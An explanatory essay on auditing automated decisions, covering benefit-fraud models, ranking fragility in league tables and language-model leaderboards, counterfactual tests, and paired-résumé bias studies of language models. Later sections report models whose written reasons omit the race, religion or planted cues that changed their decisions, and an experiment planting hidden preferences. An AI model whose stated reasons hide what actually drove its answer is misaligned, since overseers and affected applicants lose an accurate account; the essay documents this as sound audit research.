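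An agency with skewed records needs to investigate some cases at random, whatever their scores. The French benefits agency does this with 6,000 files a year. DWP also samples claims to estimate fraud and error, measuring five or six benefits directly each year. The National Audit Office reports that benefits covered by sampling made up 91% of spending in 2025–26. These estimates put Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7% a year earlier. Because the cases come from a sample, that rate doesn't depend on whom investigators suspected.

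DWP has built a random check into another model, which it uses on requests for Universal Credit advances. An advance is a repayable sum for new claimants waiting for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive both high-risk requests and control cases. The department doesn't show them a risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral, so they can't decline a request simply because its score was high. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample.

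If staff decline flagged requests more often than random ones, that is good evidence that the scores carry some information. But the ratio between the two rates doesn't show how many flagged people did something wrong. If staff decline 2% of random requests and 6% of flagged ones, the model is three times as good as chance, but 94 of every 100 people it flags had an acceptable request. With rates of 20% and 60%, the ratio would be the same, but most of the flags would be right.

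In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that the department told MPs its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. It was also more likely to refer non-UK nationals, but staff rejected their referred requests about as often as those of UK nationals. The department has promised to retrain the model.

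These comparisons all rely on the reviewer's decision being correct. A random sample removes the skew from choosing whom to check, but it can't remove reviewers' consistent mistakes. If they wrongly decline requests from people with irregular earnings, for example, the random cases will contain the same mistake as the flagged ones. An agency could detect such mistakes by having a second team or an appeals tribunal re-examine some of the decisions.

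### What the threshold costs, and whom

Even a well-chosen target doesn't settle how high a score should be before someone gets a review. An official has to compare the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of reviewing a correct claim, M the net loss from leaving an overpayment undetected, and p the probability that a claim contains one. A review then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and leaving the claim alone has an expected loss of p × M. A review is the better choice when

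p > C / (C + M)

If a needless review costs £100 in staff time and a missed overpayment loses £900, the office should review claims with a probability of overpayment above 100 / 1,000, or 10%. But a needless review also takes up the claimant's time, may delay their money, and may distress them. If the office values this harm at £200, the threshold rises to 300 / 1,200, or 25%. Claimants with probabilities between 10% and 25% would then no longer face a review, even though the model hasn't changed.

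Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits should count such burdens as part of a system's performance, because an agency can cut its own costs by moving work and delay onto applicants. DWP has measured one such burden. When staff approve an advance that the model had marked as high risk, the median payment arrives one day later than for an advance approved automatically. Even a day can matter, because people ask for advances when they need help with bills before their first payment.

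### Imperfect targets and policy choices

Every target is imperfect and choosing one is a matter of policy, but it doesn't follow that an auditor shouldn't call an agency's target wrong.

Targets differ in how far they fall short and in who bears the consequences. The hospitals' target failed by the programme's own stated aim of helping the patients with the greatest needs, because it ranked equally ill people differently. An auditor can measure that kind of failure without settling a dispute about values, and can ask for a better target.

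Other disagreements are about values. For example, whether a benefit office should look for underpayments as hard as it looks for overpayments can't be settled with a random sample. Jacobs and Wallach think people should argue about such questions openly, because putting them in mathematical terms makes them less accessible to the people the system will affect. The French agency leaves out underpayments because it estimates that most get corrected anyway. A critic can check that estimate, or accept it and still disagree with the agency's priority.

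Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then lends it authority. They propose that auditors record who chose the objective, what alternatives that person considered, why the proxy represents the social goal, and what would happen without automation. This record would make someone accountable for the choice, though the choice would still be political.

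Random checks take staff time, good measures of need may not exist, and an agency that waits for a perfect target will keep relying on staff whose judgment is also imperfect, so it is fair to compare a model with the practice it would replace. Amsterdam made that comparison, and its model did no better than the caseworkers. Another agency might find that a model with a rough target still improves on current practice, provided it judges both by what turns up in randomly chosen cases.

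## Whether the order holds under other reasonable choices

Claimant A ranks above claimant B because the city counts an earlier investigation as 3 points. With any other number of points w, A's score is 2 + w, while B's stays at 4:

| Points for an earlier investigation | A's score | B's score | Who ranks higher | Flag on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | A | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | A | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Neither | No |
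| 1 | 3 | 4 | B | No |

B overtakes A as soon as the weight falls below 2. A loses the flag even sooner, at any weight below 3.

A result is stable if it stays the same under other equally defensible choices of data or settings. Whether A's place above B is stable therefore depends on which weights the city could defend. If the city's past files rule out weights below 2.5, A belongs above B, although the flag is still in doubt. If the files fit a weight of 1 as well as 3, the city has no evidence for the order, and A ranks above B only because somebody chose 3.

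### Stability, accuracy and sampling error

An order can be stable but wrong. The hospitals that ranked patients by predicted cost could have trained ten different models to predict it, and very ill patients with little access to care might have ranked low in all ten. An unstable order is more informative, because if two equally defensible rules put A and B in opposite orders, at least one rule is wrong about the pair, though the city can't tell which. Two models that are equally accurate overall may also disagree about one person.

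Stability also differs from sampling error, which is the variation that comes from using one random sample of cases rather than another. If a city calculates its weights from 1,000 past files in its archive, a second 1,000 will give slightly different weights. A confidence interval shows roughly how much a figure would vary between such samples, and it narrows as the samples grow. But even a city that used every file in the archive would still have to make choices that can change the order, such as whether a form one day late counts as late and whether an investigation from ten years ago counts as much as one from last year.

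Some pairs of claimants keep the same order under any positive weights. For example, a claimant with two late forms and an earlier investigation always ranks above both A and B, because that claimant has at least as much of each feature as they do. The order of A and B can change with the weights, because A has the investigation and B has more late forms.

### University league tables

Compilers of university league tables work much as the city does. They measure several features, which they call indicators, multiply each by a weight, and add up the results. Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011), in *Rickety numbers*, tested two well-known tables, one from Shanghai's Jiao Tong University and one from the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES). Each used six indicators. The researchers recalculated both tables many times, changing three things:

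- the indicators, using all six or leaving one out
- the weights, using the published ones, equal ones, or weights from either of two statistical methods
- the way of combining them, by adding, by multiplying, or by giving points for a university's place on each indicator

The top of the 2008 Shanghai table was fairly stable. *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) reports that its first five universities stayed in the top five in about three quarters of the simulations or more. Further down, the University of California, San Francisco ranked 18th but could come anywhere from 6th to 100th. The THES table was much less stable. MIT ranked 9th, but its plausible range was 4th to 35th, and it came between 6th and 10th in only 13% of the simulations.

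*Higher Education Rankings* by Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), an earlier report on the 2007 tables, helps explain why the leaders moved least. Most universities with very uncertain positions were middling on most indicators, so their rank depended on which strengths counted most. Harvard was in the top five of both tables in every simulation.

The compilers could fairly object to some of these simulations, because THES gave its survey of academics 40% of the weight and a table without it arguably measures something else. But milder changes also changed the order. When Saisana and D'Hombres only made the six THES weights equal, half of the 88 universities in their study moved by six places or fewer, while the most affected tenth moved by 17 or more.

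Saisana and colleagues conclude that the tables can't support claims about individual universities or countries, though comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, are more robust. A student choosing between the universities ranked 18th and 30th would learn very little from the tables.

Published weights can also mislead people about what drives the order. Paruolo and colleagues describe a dean who ranks teachers by adding their hours of teaching to their number of publications. The two have equal weights, but publications vary far more (a variance of 614, against 116 for hours). Publications therefore account for about 83% of the variation in the total, and teaching hours for about 8%. The dean changes the weights to 0.7 for teaching and 0.3 for publications, and a professor complains that the department now disregards publishing. But the new weights make the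 two matter about equally, since the weighted variances are 57 for teaching (0.7² × 116) and 55 for publications (0.3² × 614).

The city's rule could have the same problem. Suppose the city has investigated hardly any of its claimants before, but their address changes range from 0 to 12. Address changes would then decide most of the order, even though they have the smallest weight in the rule.

Compilers of rankings usually publish their weights. Paruolo and colleagues quote a 2009 report in which a commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz praised this openness but complained that the weights' "normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified".

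### How votes become a ranking of language models

Companies that build or buy language models use league tables too. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A user asks a question, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site combines thousands of these votes into a single ranking.

It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Each language model i gets a score θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

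chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the conversion used in logistic regression, applied to the difference between two scores instead of a raw score. Suppose model X scores 2.2, Y scores 1.1 and Z scores 0. X is 1.1 ahead of Y, which gives it a 75% chance of winning a vote between them, and Y has the same chance against Z. X is 2.2 ahead of Z, so its chance is 90%. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change these chances.

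A computer estimates the scores by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A vote influences the scores more when its outcome is further from the predicted chance. X has a predicted 0.9 chance of beating Z and a 0.75 chance of beating Y, so a loss to Z lowers X's score more than a loss to Y.

### Finding the votes that matter most

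Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of such a list. They couldn't try every combination, because even the pairs of votes in a set of 57,477 number about 1.65 billion. Their method takes a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and note the order.
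2. Choose two language models, one inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. To test first place, for example, compare the leader with the runner-up.
3. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two would change without it. The estimate comes from a formula, so the computer doesn't have to refit the model thousands of times.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the total.
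5. Refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, go on to the next pair.

Because the last step is a refit, any reversal the method reports is real. The method can still miss reversals, because several votes may have a large effect together even though none stands out alone. The whole check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

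The number of votes that had to go before first place changed varied enormously:

| Ranking | Who judged the answers | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
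| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, a single vote was enough to change which models were in the top ten, and two votes decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In each of those two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answer each time.

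MT-bench was much more robust. It consists of 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think this care probably explains the result. But MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have left a wider gap between first and second place. Their study doesn't separate the two explanations.

Replacing people with AI judges did not consistently make the rankings more or less fragile. Human votes produced a more fragile ranking than AI votes on Chatbot Arena, but a less fragile one on MT-bench.

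Random removal has a much smaller effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, the top model stayed first in 77 trials. On every other ranking in the table, the top model stayed first in all 100. A confidence interval describes this kind of random variation, so it can make a lead look secure even when removing a few particular votes would change which model is first.

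LMArena also publishes ranks that take confidence intervals into account. A model drops one place for each rival whose interval lies entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. On Chatbot Arena, changing the set of models in first place under this rule took 29 votes, up from 2 but still only 0.05% of the total.

Deleting two votes just because they hurt a particular model would be indefensible, but people who run such a site have to decide which votes to count, and reasonable rules could easily differ by more than two votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 LMArena votes from 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although the answers often barely differed. An analyst might keep or discard those votes without trying to favour any model.

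A benefit office could run the same check on its own model. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, and the method extends to other statistical analyses. The office could find out how many past files it would have to remove before the weight on an earlier investigation fell below 2. If removing five files out of 10,000 were enough, a caseworker should read those five.

### The mix of questions

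The overall LMArena ranking also depends on what users ask. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found that software development and AI made up about 30% of them. They ranked the models within each topic and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

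Some models ranked much higher within a single topic than they did overall. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Topic rankings use fewer votes, so some of these differences must be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain minimax-m1's record in mathematics.

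The mix of questions in effect gives each topic a weight, though nobody chose those weights. A firm that wants a model to clean up its spreadsheets would do better with the data-processing list, and a firm that writes advertisements would need a different one. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose topics and set their weights. This makes the choice of weights visible, but a vendor could use the same tool to find weights that put its own product first.

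More votes would make any of these lists more stable, but not a better measure of correctness. If voters consistently favour a clear layout over a correct result, more votes won't remove that bias. On mathematical questions where two AI models judged one answer right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

### Twenty-six ways to give the same test

Multiple-choice tests don't need voters because each question has a known answer, but someone still has to decide how to put the questions to the model and how to read its replies. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 openly available models the same 3,679 questions under 26 settings.

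In 24 of the settings, the model wrote its answer. These settings combined six orders of the answer options with four formats, such as labelling the options with letters or with digits. The other two used likelihood scoring, which takes the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. All 26 settings appear in published evaluations, and Parupudi designed none of them to cause errors. The models answered without random variation, so differences in each model's scores came only from the settings.

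Four models came first in at least one setting:

| Model | Settings in which it came first | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 16 | Median of 181.5 questions |
| qwen3-14b | 8 | Median of 98.5 questions |
| mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 3 questions |
| llama3.3-70b | 1 | 1 question |

The score of gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89%. Random guessing would get about 25% on four-option questions, so the lowest score can hardly reflect what the model knows.

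The wins of the last two models in the table are easier to dismiss, because they came only under likelihood scoring and by margins that could easily have gone the other way. Parupudi accepts that some readers will consider that method unsuitable for chat models. Removing one of the four tests that supplied the questions also reduces the number of winners from four to three. But excluding likelihood scoring still leaves 24 settings with two clear winners. When Parupudi changed only the option labels, from letters to digits, first place passed from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six orders, even though the choice of labels seems irrelevant to which model is better.

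Small changes to the wording of test questions can also change the ranking. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos and extra spaces to questions or paraphrased them, and checked samples to make sure that the right answers stayed the same. A single type of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. The most harmful change to words or spacing on each test lowered the scores of two leading commercial models from 2025, by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. The researchers ran each version once, so some answers may have changed because of randomness in the model instead of the wording.

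A developer can benefit from this sensitivity without cheating. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They had language models write about 40 instructions for each of 11 tasks, and checked by hand that the instructions suited the task. When one model used its best instructions while its rivals kept the default ones, it could rise from fifth to third. Any of the six could come first if it used its best instructions and its rivals used their worst. No real competition would work that way, so this second result only shows how far wording could shift the order. The first could happen if a developer simply tried several instructions and reported the one that worked best.

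### Near-ties and wide gaps

One could reply that a fragile first place is usually a near-tie. If one model beats another by 5,001 votes to 4,999, removing three of the winner's votes, or 0.03% of the total, reverses the order. That doesn't mean the voting was faulty, because the two models were about equally popular.

There is good evidence for this reply. Huang and colleagues found that orders were more fragile when scores were close. They also tested American professional basketball, where results aren't a matter of opinion, and found that removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. But near-ties don't fully explain this fragility. When they excluded the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the second- through fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63, still only about 0.1% of the votes.

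Anyone who gives this reply also accepts the main point, that numbering two practically tied models 1 and 2 implies a difference the evidence doesn't support. When there are 20 places, an applicant ranked 20th gains a great deal over an equally good applicant ranked 21st.

A wide gap is better evidence than a narrow one that two models' order will hold. In Parupudi's standard setting, mixtral-8x7b scored 8.2 percentage points above the last-place model, and it stayed ahead of that model in all 26 settings. Two models separated by 0.1 points changed order in 21 of them. The size of the gap isn't a perfect guide, since one pair 5.8 points apart still changed order in eight settings.

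Parupudi also used a stricter test, comparing neighbouring models only on questions where neither model's result changed across the 26 settings. On those questions, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and the other two tied. He concludes that questions whose results change with the settings produce almost all the gaps in the ranking.

That test seems too strict to show that an order is unfounded. It keeps between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 questions for each pair, and a question can favour one model only if that model is right 26 times and the other is wrong 26 times. Even the pair with an 8.2-point gap, whose order never reversed, fails it. Counting how often a pair changes order is fairer, and by that measure some of the ranking holds. Parupudi claims that a single setting can't establish the order of neighbouring models, not that the models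 are equally capable or that multiple-choice tests carry no information about capability.

### Showing ranges, tiers and ties

Most of these researchers recommend publishing the uncertainty along with the result. Saisana and D'Hombres would give each university a range of positions instead of a single rank. Parupudi would report a range of scores and describe the test settings in full, starting with how the answers were scored. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen would test models with several instructions and show how much the scores vary.

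The city could do something similar at almost no cost. If it considers any whole-number weight from 1 to 4 defensible for an earlier investigation, the caseworker could see this:

```
           Score   Range    Versions that flag the claim
CLAIM A      5     3 to 6             2 of 4
CLAIM B      4     4                  0 of 4

A ranks above B in 2 versions, ties in 1, ranks below in 1
```

The original chart for A was correct, but it didn't show the caseworker that two of these four weights would have removed the flag. The new display is reliable only if the city chooses the range of weights honestly. If the city tried only weights of 3 and 4, A's flag would look secure, so the city should also publish its reasons for leaving out 1 and 2.

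Tiers, which group cases that the evidence can't separate, are easier to read than ranges, but they can split cases whose ranges overlap. Suppose X's plausible scores run from 50 to 60, Y's from 55 to 65, and Z's from 62 to 70. Y overlaps with both X and Z, but Z is clearly above X. Any tier line between X and Z will therefore separate Y from one of them. Showing the ranges beside the tiers lets readers see which cases are close to a line.

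When only one place is left and two people's score ranges overlap, an official can't choose between them from the ranges alone. The official could look at both files more closely, or choose at random where the law allows it. Either would be easier to defend to the person who loses out than a decision based on a one-point difference that depends on an arbitrary weight.

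## Changing the input to see what the result depends on

In a counterfactual test, someone changes one thing about an input, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the result changes. For example, claimant A has a score of 5, exactly the city's threshold. If the city changes one entry in A's file to show no earlier investigation, the score falls to 2 and the flag disappears.

Anyone who can submit a file and read the result can run the test without seeing the model's weights or code, so it works as well on Rotterdam's 500 decision trees or a language model as on the city's one-line rule.

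An auditor can use the test to find out whether a feature matters, and a claimant can use it to learn what would have changed the result. Researchers also use it to look for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex.

### One change at a time

Here is what happens to A's score when the city changes one entry and leaves the others alone:

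| Change to A's file | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes |
| No earlier investigation | 2 | No |
| No late form | 3 | No |
| One address change | 6 | Yes |

A's flag depends on both the earlier investigation and the late form, since the flag disappears when either one is removed. A written reason that mentioned only the late form would be correct but incomplete.

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter. Suppose claimant C has three late forms, two address changes and an earlier investigation, worth 6, 2 and 3 points, for a total of 11. C would score 5 without the late forms, 9 without the address changes and 8 without the investigation. C would still be flagged each time, so an auditor who looked only at the flag might conclude that none of these features mattered. Comparing scores avoids this mistake, but some systems output only the decision. The auditor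 could then change two features at once, but the French benefits model's 17 features make 136 pairs, and Rotterdam's 315 make 49,455.

Each test also covers only one file. The city would have to repeat the change on a few thousand files and count the flags that disappear to find out how often an earlier investigation decides a flag. It would still need a reason why flags should depend on past investigations.

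### Advice on getting a different result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people the results of such tests as explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. A's explanation might read: "If you had sent every form on time, we would not have selected your claim."

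Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Each explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the person, so the agency doesn't have to disclose the model's internal logic. The paper presents this as a balance between openness and other interests, such as trade secrets and other people's privacy.

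The most useful statement for one of these aims may be useless for another. A can send forms on time in future but can't undo an investigation. If A wants to contest the flag, though, knowing about the investigation is more useful, especially if it found nothing. A city that tells A only about the late forms has told the truth but withheld A's best argument. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations that select some features and withhold others give decision-makers unchecked power.

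They also list assumptions that such advice relies on, and each can fail in ordinary cases:

- The change corresponds to something the person can do. "Send your forms on time" doesn't help a claimant whose forms were late because the city posted them late.
- Changes to different features are comparable. Calling one fewer late form a "smaller" change than one fewer move requires a common scale. Developers may take it from how widely each feature varies in the training data, which says nothing about how hard either change is for the claimant.
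- The features matter only to this decision. A claimant who stays in a damp flat to avoid another address change may lose more than a review would have cost.
- The model stays the same. If the city retrains its model next year, A could follow the advice and still get a flag.
- Going further in the recommended direction never hurts. A loan model made of decision trees could accept an income of £32,000 and refuse one of £36,000, so an applicant who did better than the advice might be refused again.
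- The outcome is a simple yes or no. An applicant who follows a lender's advice may get the loan, but at an interest rate that makes it a bad deal.

An agency could tailor its advice to each person's circumstances, but it would need to know much more about people's lives. It could also give everyone several alternatives, but each one reveals a little more of a model the agency may want to keep hidden.

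Advice that works doesn't show that the original decision was justified. If the city's model added 2 points to any claim submitted on a Thursday, advising people to submit on a Wednesday would work, but that wouldn't make the rule any more defensible.

### Pairs of job applications

Economists used paired applications to study employers long before anyone used them to test software. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

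Hiring software can have similar problems. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal Amazon tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". In an early test in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that three language models that match résumés to jobs favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Most of the largest American firms use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

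Later studies have covered more models and more kinds of decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) stayed closest to the economists' method and asked models whether to call an applicant for a phone screen. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models realistic details about the employer and asked whether to offer an interview. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for any detail that changed a decision without appearing in the reasons the model gave. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate a salary.

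| Study | Models | Applications | What differed | Main effect | Did the written reasons mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 pairs per model | First and last name | From 2.1 points in favour of White names to 3.0 points in favour of Black names | The models gave one-word answers |
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 | About 110 real IT résumés | Signs of race or gender, mainly names | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants | Never |
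| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 | 1,336 résumés paired with a job description | Names, pronouns and other details | 3 to 5 points in favour of female applicants and Black-sounding names | In no more than 30% of changed decisions |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 2,484 résumés, 12 versions each | Names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for male versions | Not measured |

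Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real American job adverts and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one was White-named and the other Black-named. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the 24,024 pairs. Researchers compare the two counts because random variation should favour each group about equally often.

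Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, though the evidence was weak for two of them, and four showed no clear gap.

Names can change many decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3 points, but its decision differed within 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of those differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, which doesn't help an applicant who missed a call because of a name.

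### Small changes in the setting

Karvonen and Marks found that the gap can depend on details that have nothing to do with the applicant. All their prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple setting, like those of earlier studies, four openly available models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

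Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about wanting people from all backgrounds, the most obvious possible cause of the gaps, and retested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gaps of similar size remained. The gap disappeared when they had commercial models reason before answering, but it came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests a model with a short prompt and then uses a longer one has therefore not tested the system it uses.

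The result can also depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models pairs of Australian résumés and asked which applicant was better. When the models had to choose, they appeared to select minority applicants only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, but this apparent discrimination came from the design of the test. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

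The studies' results also differ on who benefits. Most newer models favoured women when deciding whom to call or interview. But when Keita and colleagues told five models to base a salary on the entire profile, all five gave higher average estimates for men. They used mostly different models from the other studies, so the change in question may not be the only cause of the different results. Still, a company that tests only its interview decisions would have no evidence about the salaries its software suggests.

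### Reasons that leave out the difference

Karvonen and Marks also examined the reasons that models wrote. For the conditions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had shown significant gaps, they searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. No reason mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, had changed its decision when the sign of race or gender changed. None of its reasoning mentioned either one.

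A pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues shows how a model's stated reasons can leave out what a decision depends on without including any obviously false statement. The applications had the same finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other, with the stated reason that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A supervisor who read only one of the decisions would probably find it sensible.

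Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its reasons cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues had one language model read a few applications and suggest details that might matter, rather than choosing religion in advance. Their software then wrote versions of each application with and without each detail, ran them all through the model being tested, and kept the details that shifted decisions but that the model seldom gave as a reason. It found some that few auditors would have thought to test. For example, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a software job whose description didn't mention languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

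To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain details and to leave them out of its reasons. The method caught 85% of these planted preferences, but it can't show how often models omit what influenced them, because it discards every detail that the reasons mention often. An omitted detail may also be a legitimate consideration, and they leave it to the user to decide whether it is.

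Changing a candidate's name can change the reasons a model gives, even when the facts in those reasons stay the same. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models and found that the instability came mainly from the evaluative language rather than the facts taken from the résumé. A recruiter who reads only the summary could be influenced by the name without seeing it.

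### What a changed name leaves unchanged

A test that changes only the name holds everything else fixed, including details correlated with race. A model that gives the same result for every name but prefers graduates of certain colleges would pass the test and could still treat Black and White applicants differently.

Removing names has the same weakness. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés without names, all listing English as the only language, then varied a short passage about community work and interests. The models identified the applicant's background 75.7% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, and succeeded between 8.6% and 69% of the time when the clues were faintest.

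A model may be able to infer someone's background without using it. When Chen and Xiao had models score the same résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. But when Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

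Colleges also differ in prestige and region, so this alone doesn't show that the models reacted to race. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a separate set of invented cases to find the patterns in each model's internal activity that distinguish Black from White people. When they set those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the model read the résumés, the college effect became much smaller, which is good evidence that race explained much of it.

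Some altered files describe people who are unlikely or impossible. Arcuschin and colleagues' software gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, which is unusual but possible. If a tester changed an applicant's age to 19 but left 20 years of work experience, the result would be impossible. Testers can learn little about how a model treats real applicants from its reaction to such files, but they can remove the worst cases. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, a second model checked the altered files and removed 42% of the details proposed for testing, and its judgments of their quality mostly matched those of human reviewers.

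The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is not a separate attribute that a tester can switch while everything else about a person stays the same, because it consists largely of how a society treats people and what it associates with them. Changing Emily to Lakisha can also change more than the apparent race. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names convey education, income and citizenship as well. Even a title can be a problem, since "Mrs." indicates that a person is married as well as female.

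A test can easily change more than it seems to. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the female versions described applicants with words such as "understanding" and "people manager", while the male versions used "technical" and "technical lead". To separate the effects of wording and gender, the researchers combined each set of words with both male and female names, titles and pronouns in 300 résumés. The male-associated words raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

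Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strong against claims to have measured the whole effect of race, but it is a much weaker defense for an employer whose software responds to names. If Emily gets an interview and Lakisha, with the same qualifications, doesn't, the employer has no good reason for the difference, whatever the model associated with the names. Testing many names also keeps any single name's associations from deciding the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 distinct full names for each group.

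When a model fails a well-designed paired test, the employer has good reason to doubt its decisions. A pass is weaker evidence that its decisions are sound, and it applies only to the cue, prompt and kind of decision tested.

### Planting a cue to test written reasons

The same method can test whether a language model's reasons mention what influenced its answer. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A tester who wants to check that reasoning can plant an influence:

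1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points elsewhere, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to B.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought say that the professor's opinion played a part.

If the cue changes the answer on 40 questions out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the cue on 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 60 questions are left out because the cue didn't change those answers, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

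In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that cues of this kind could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

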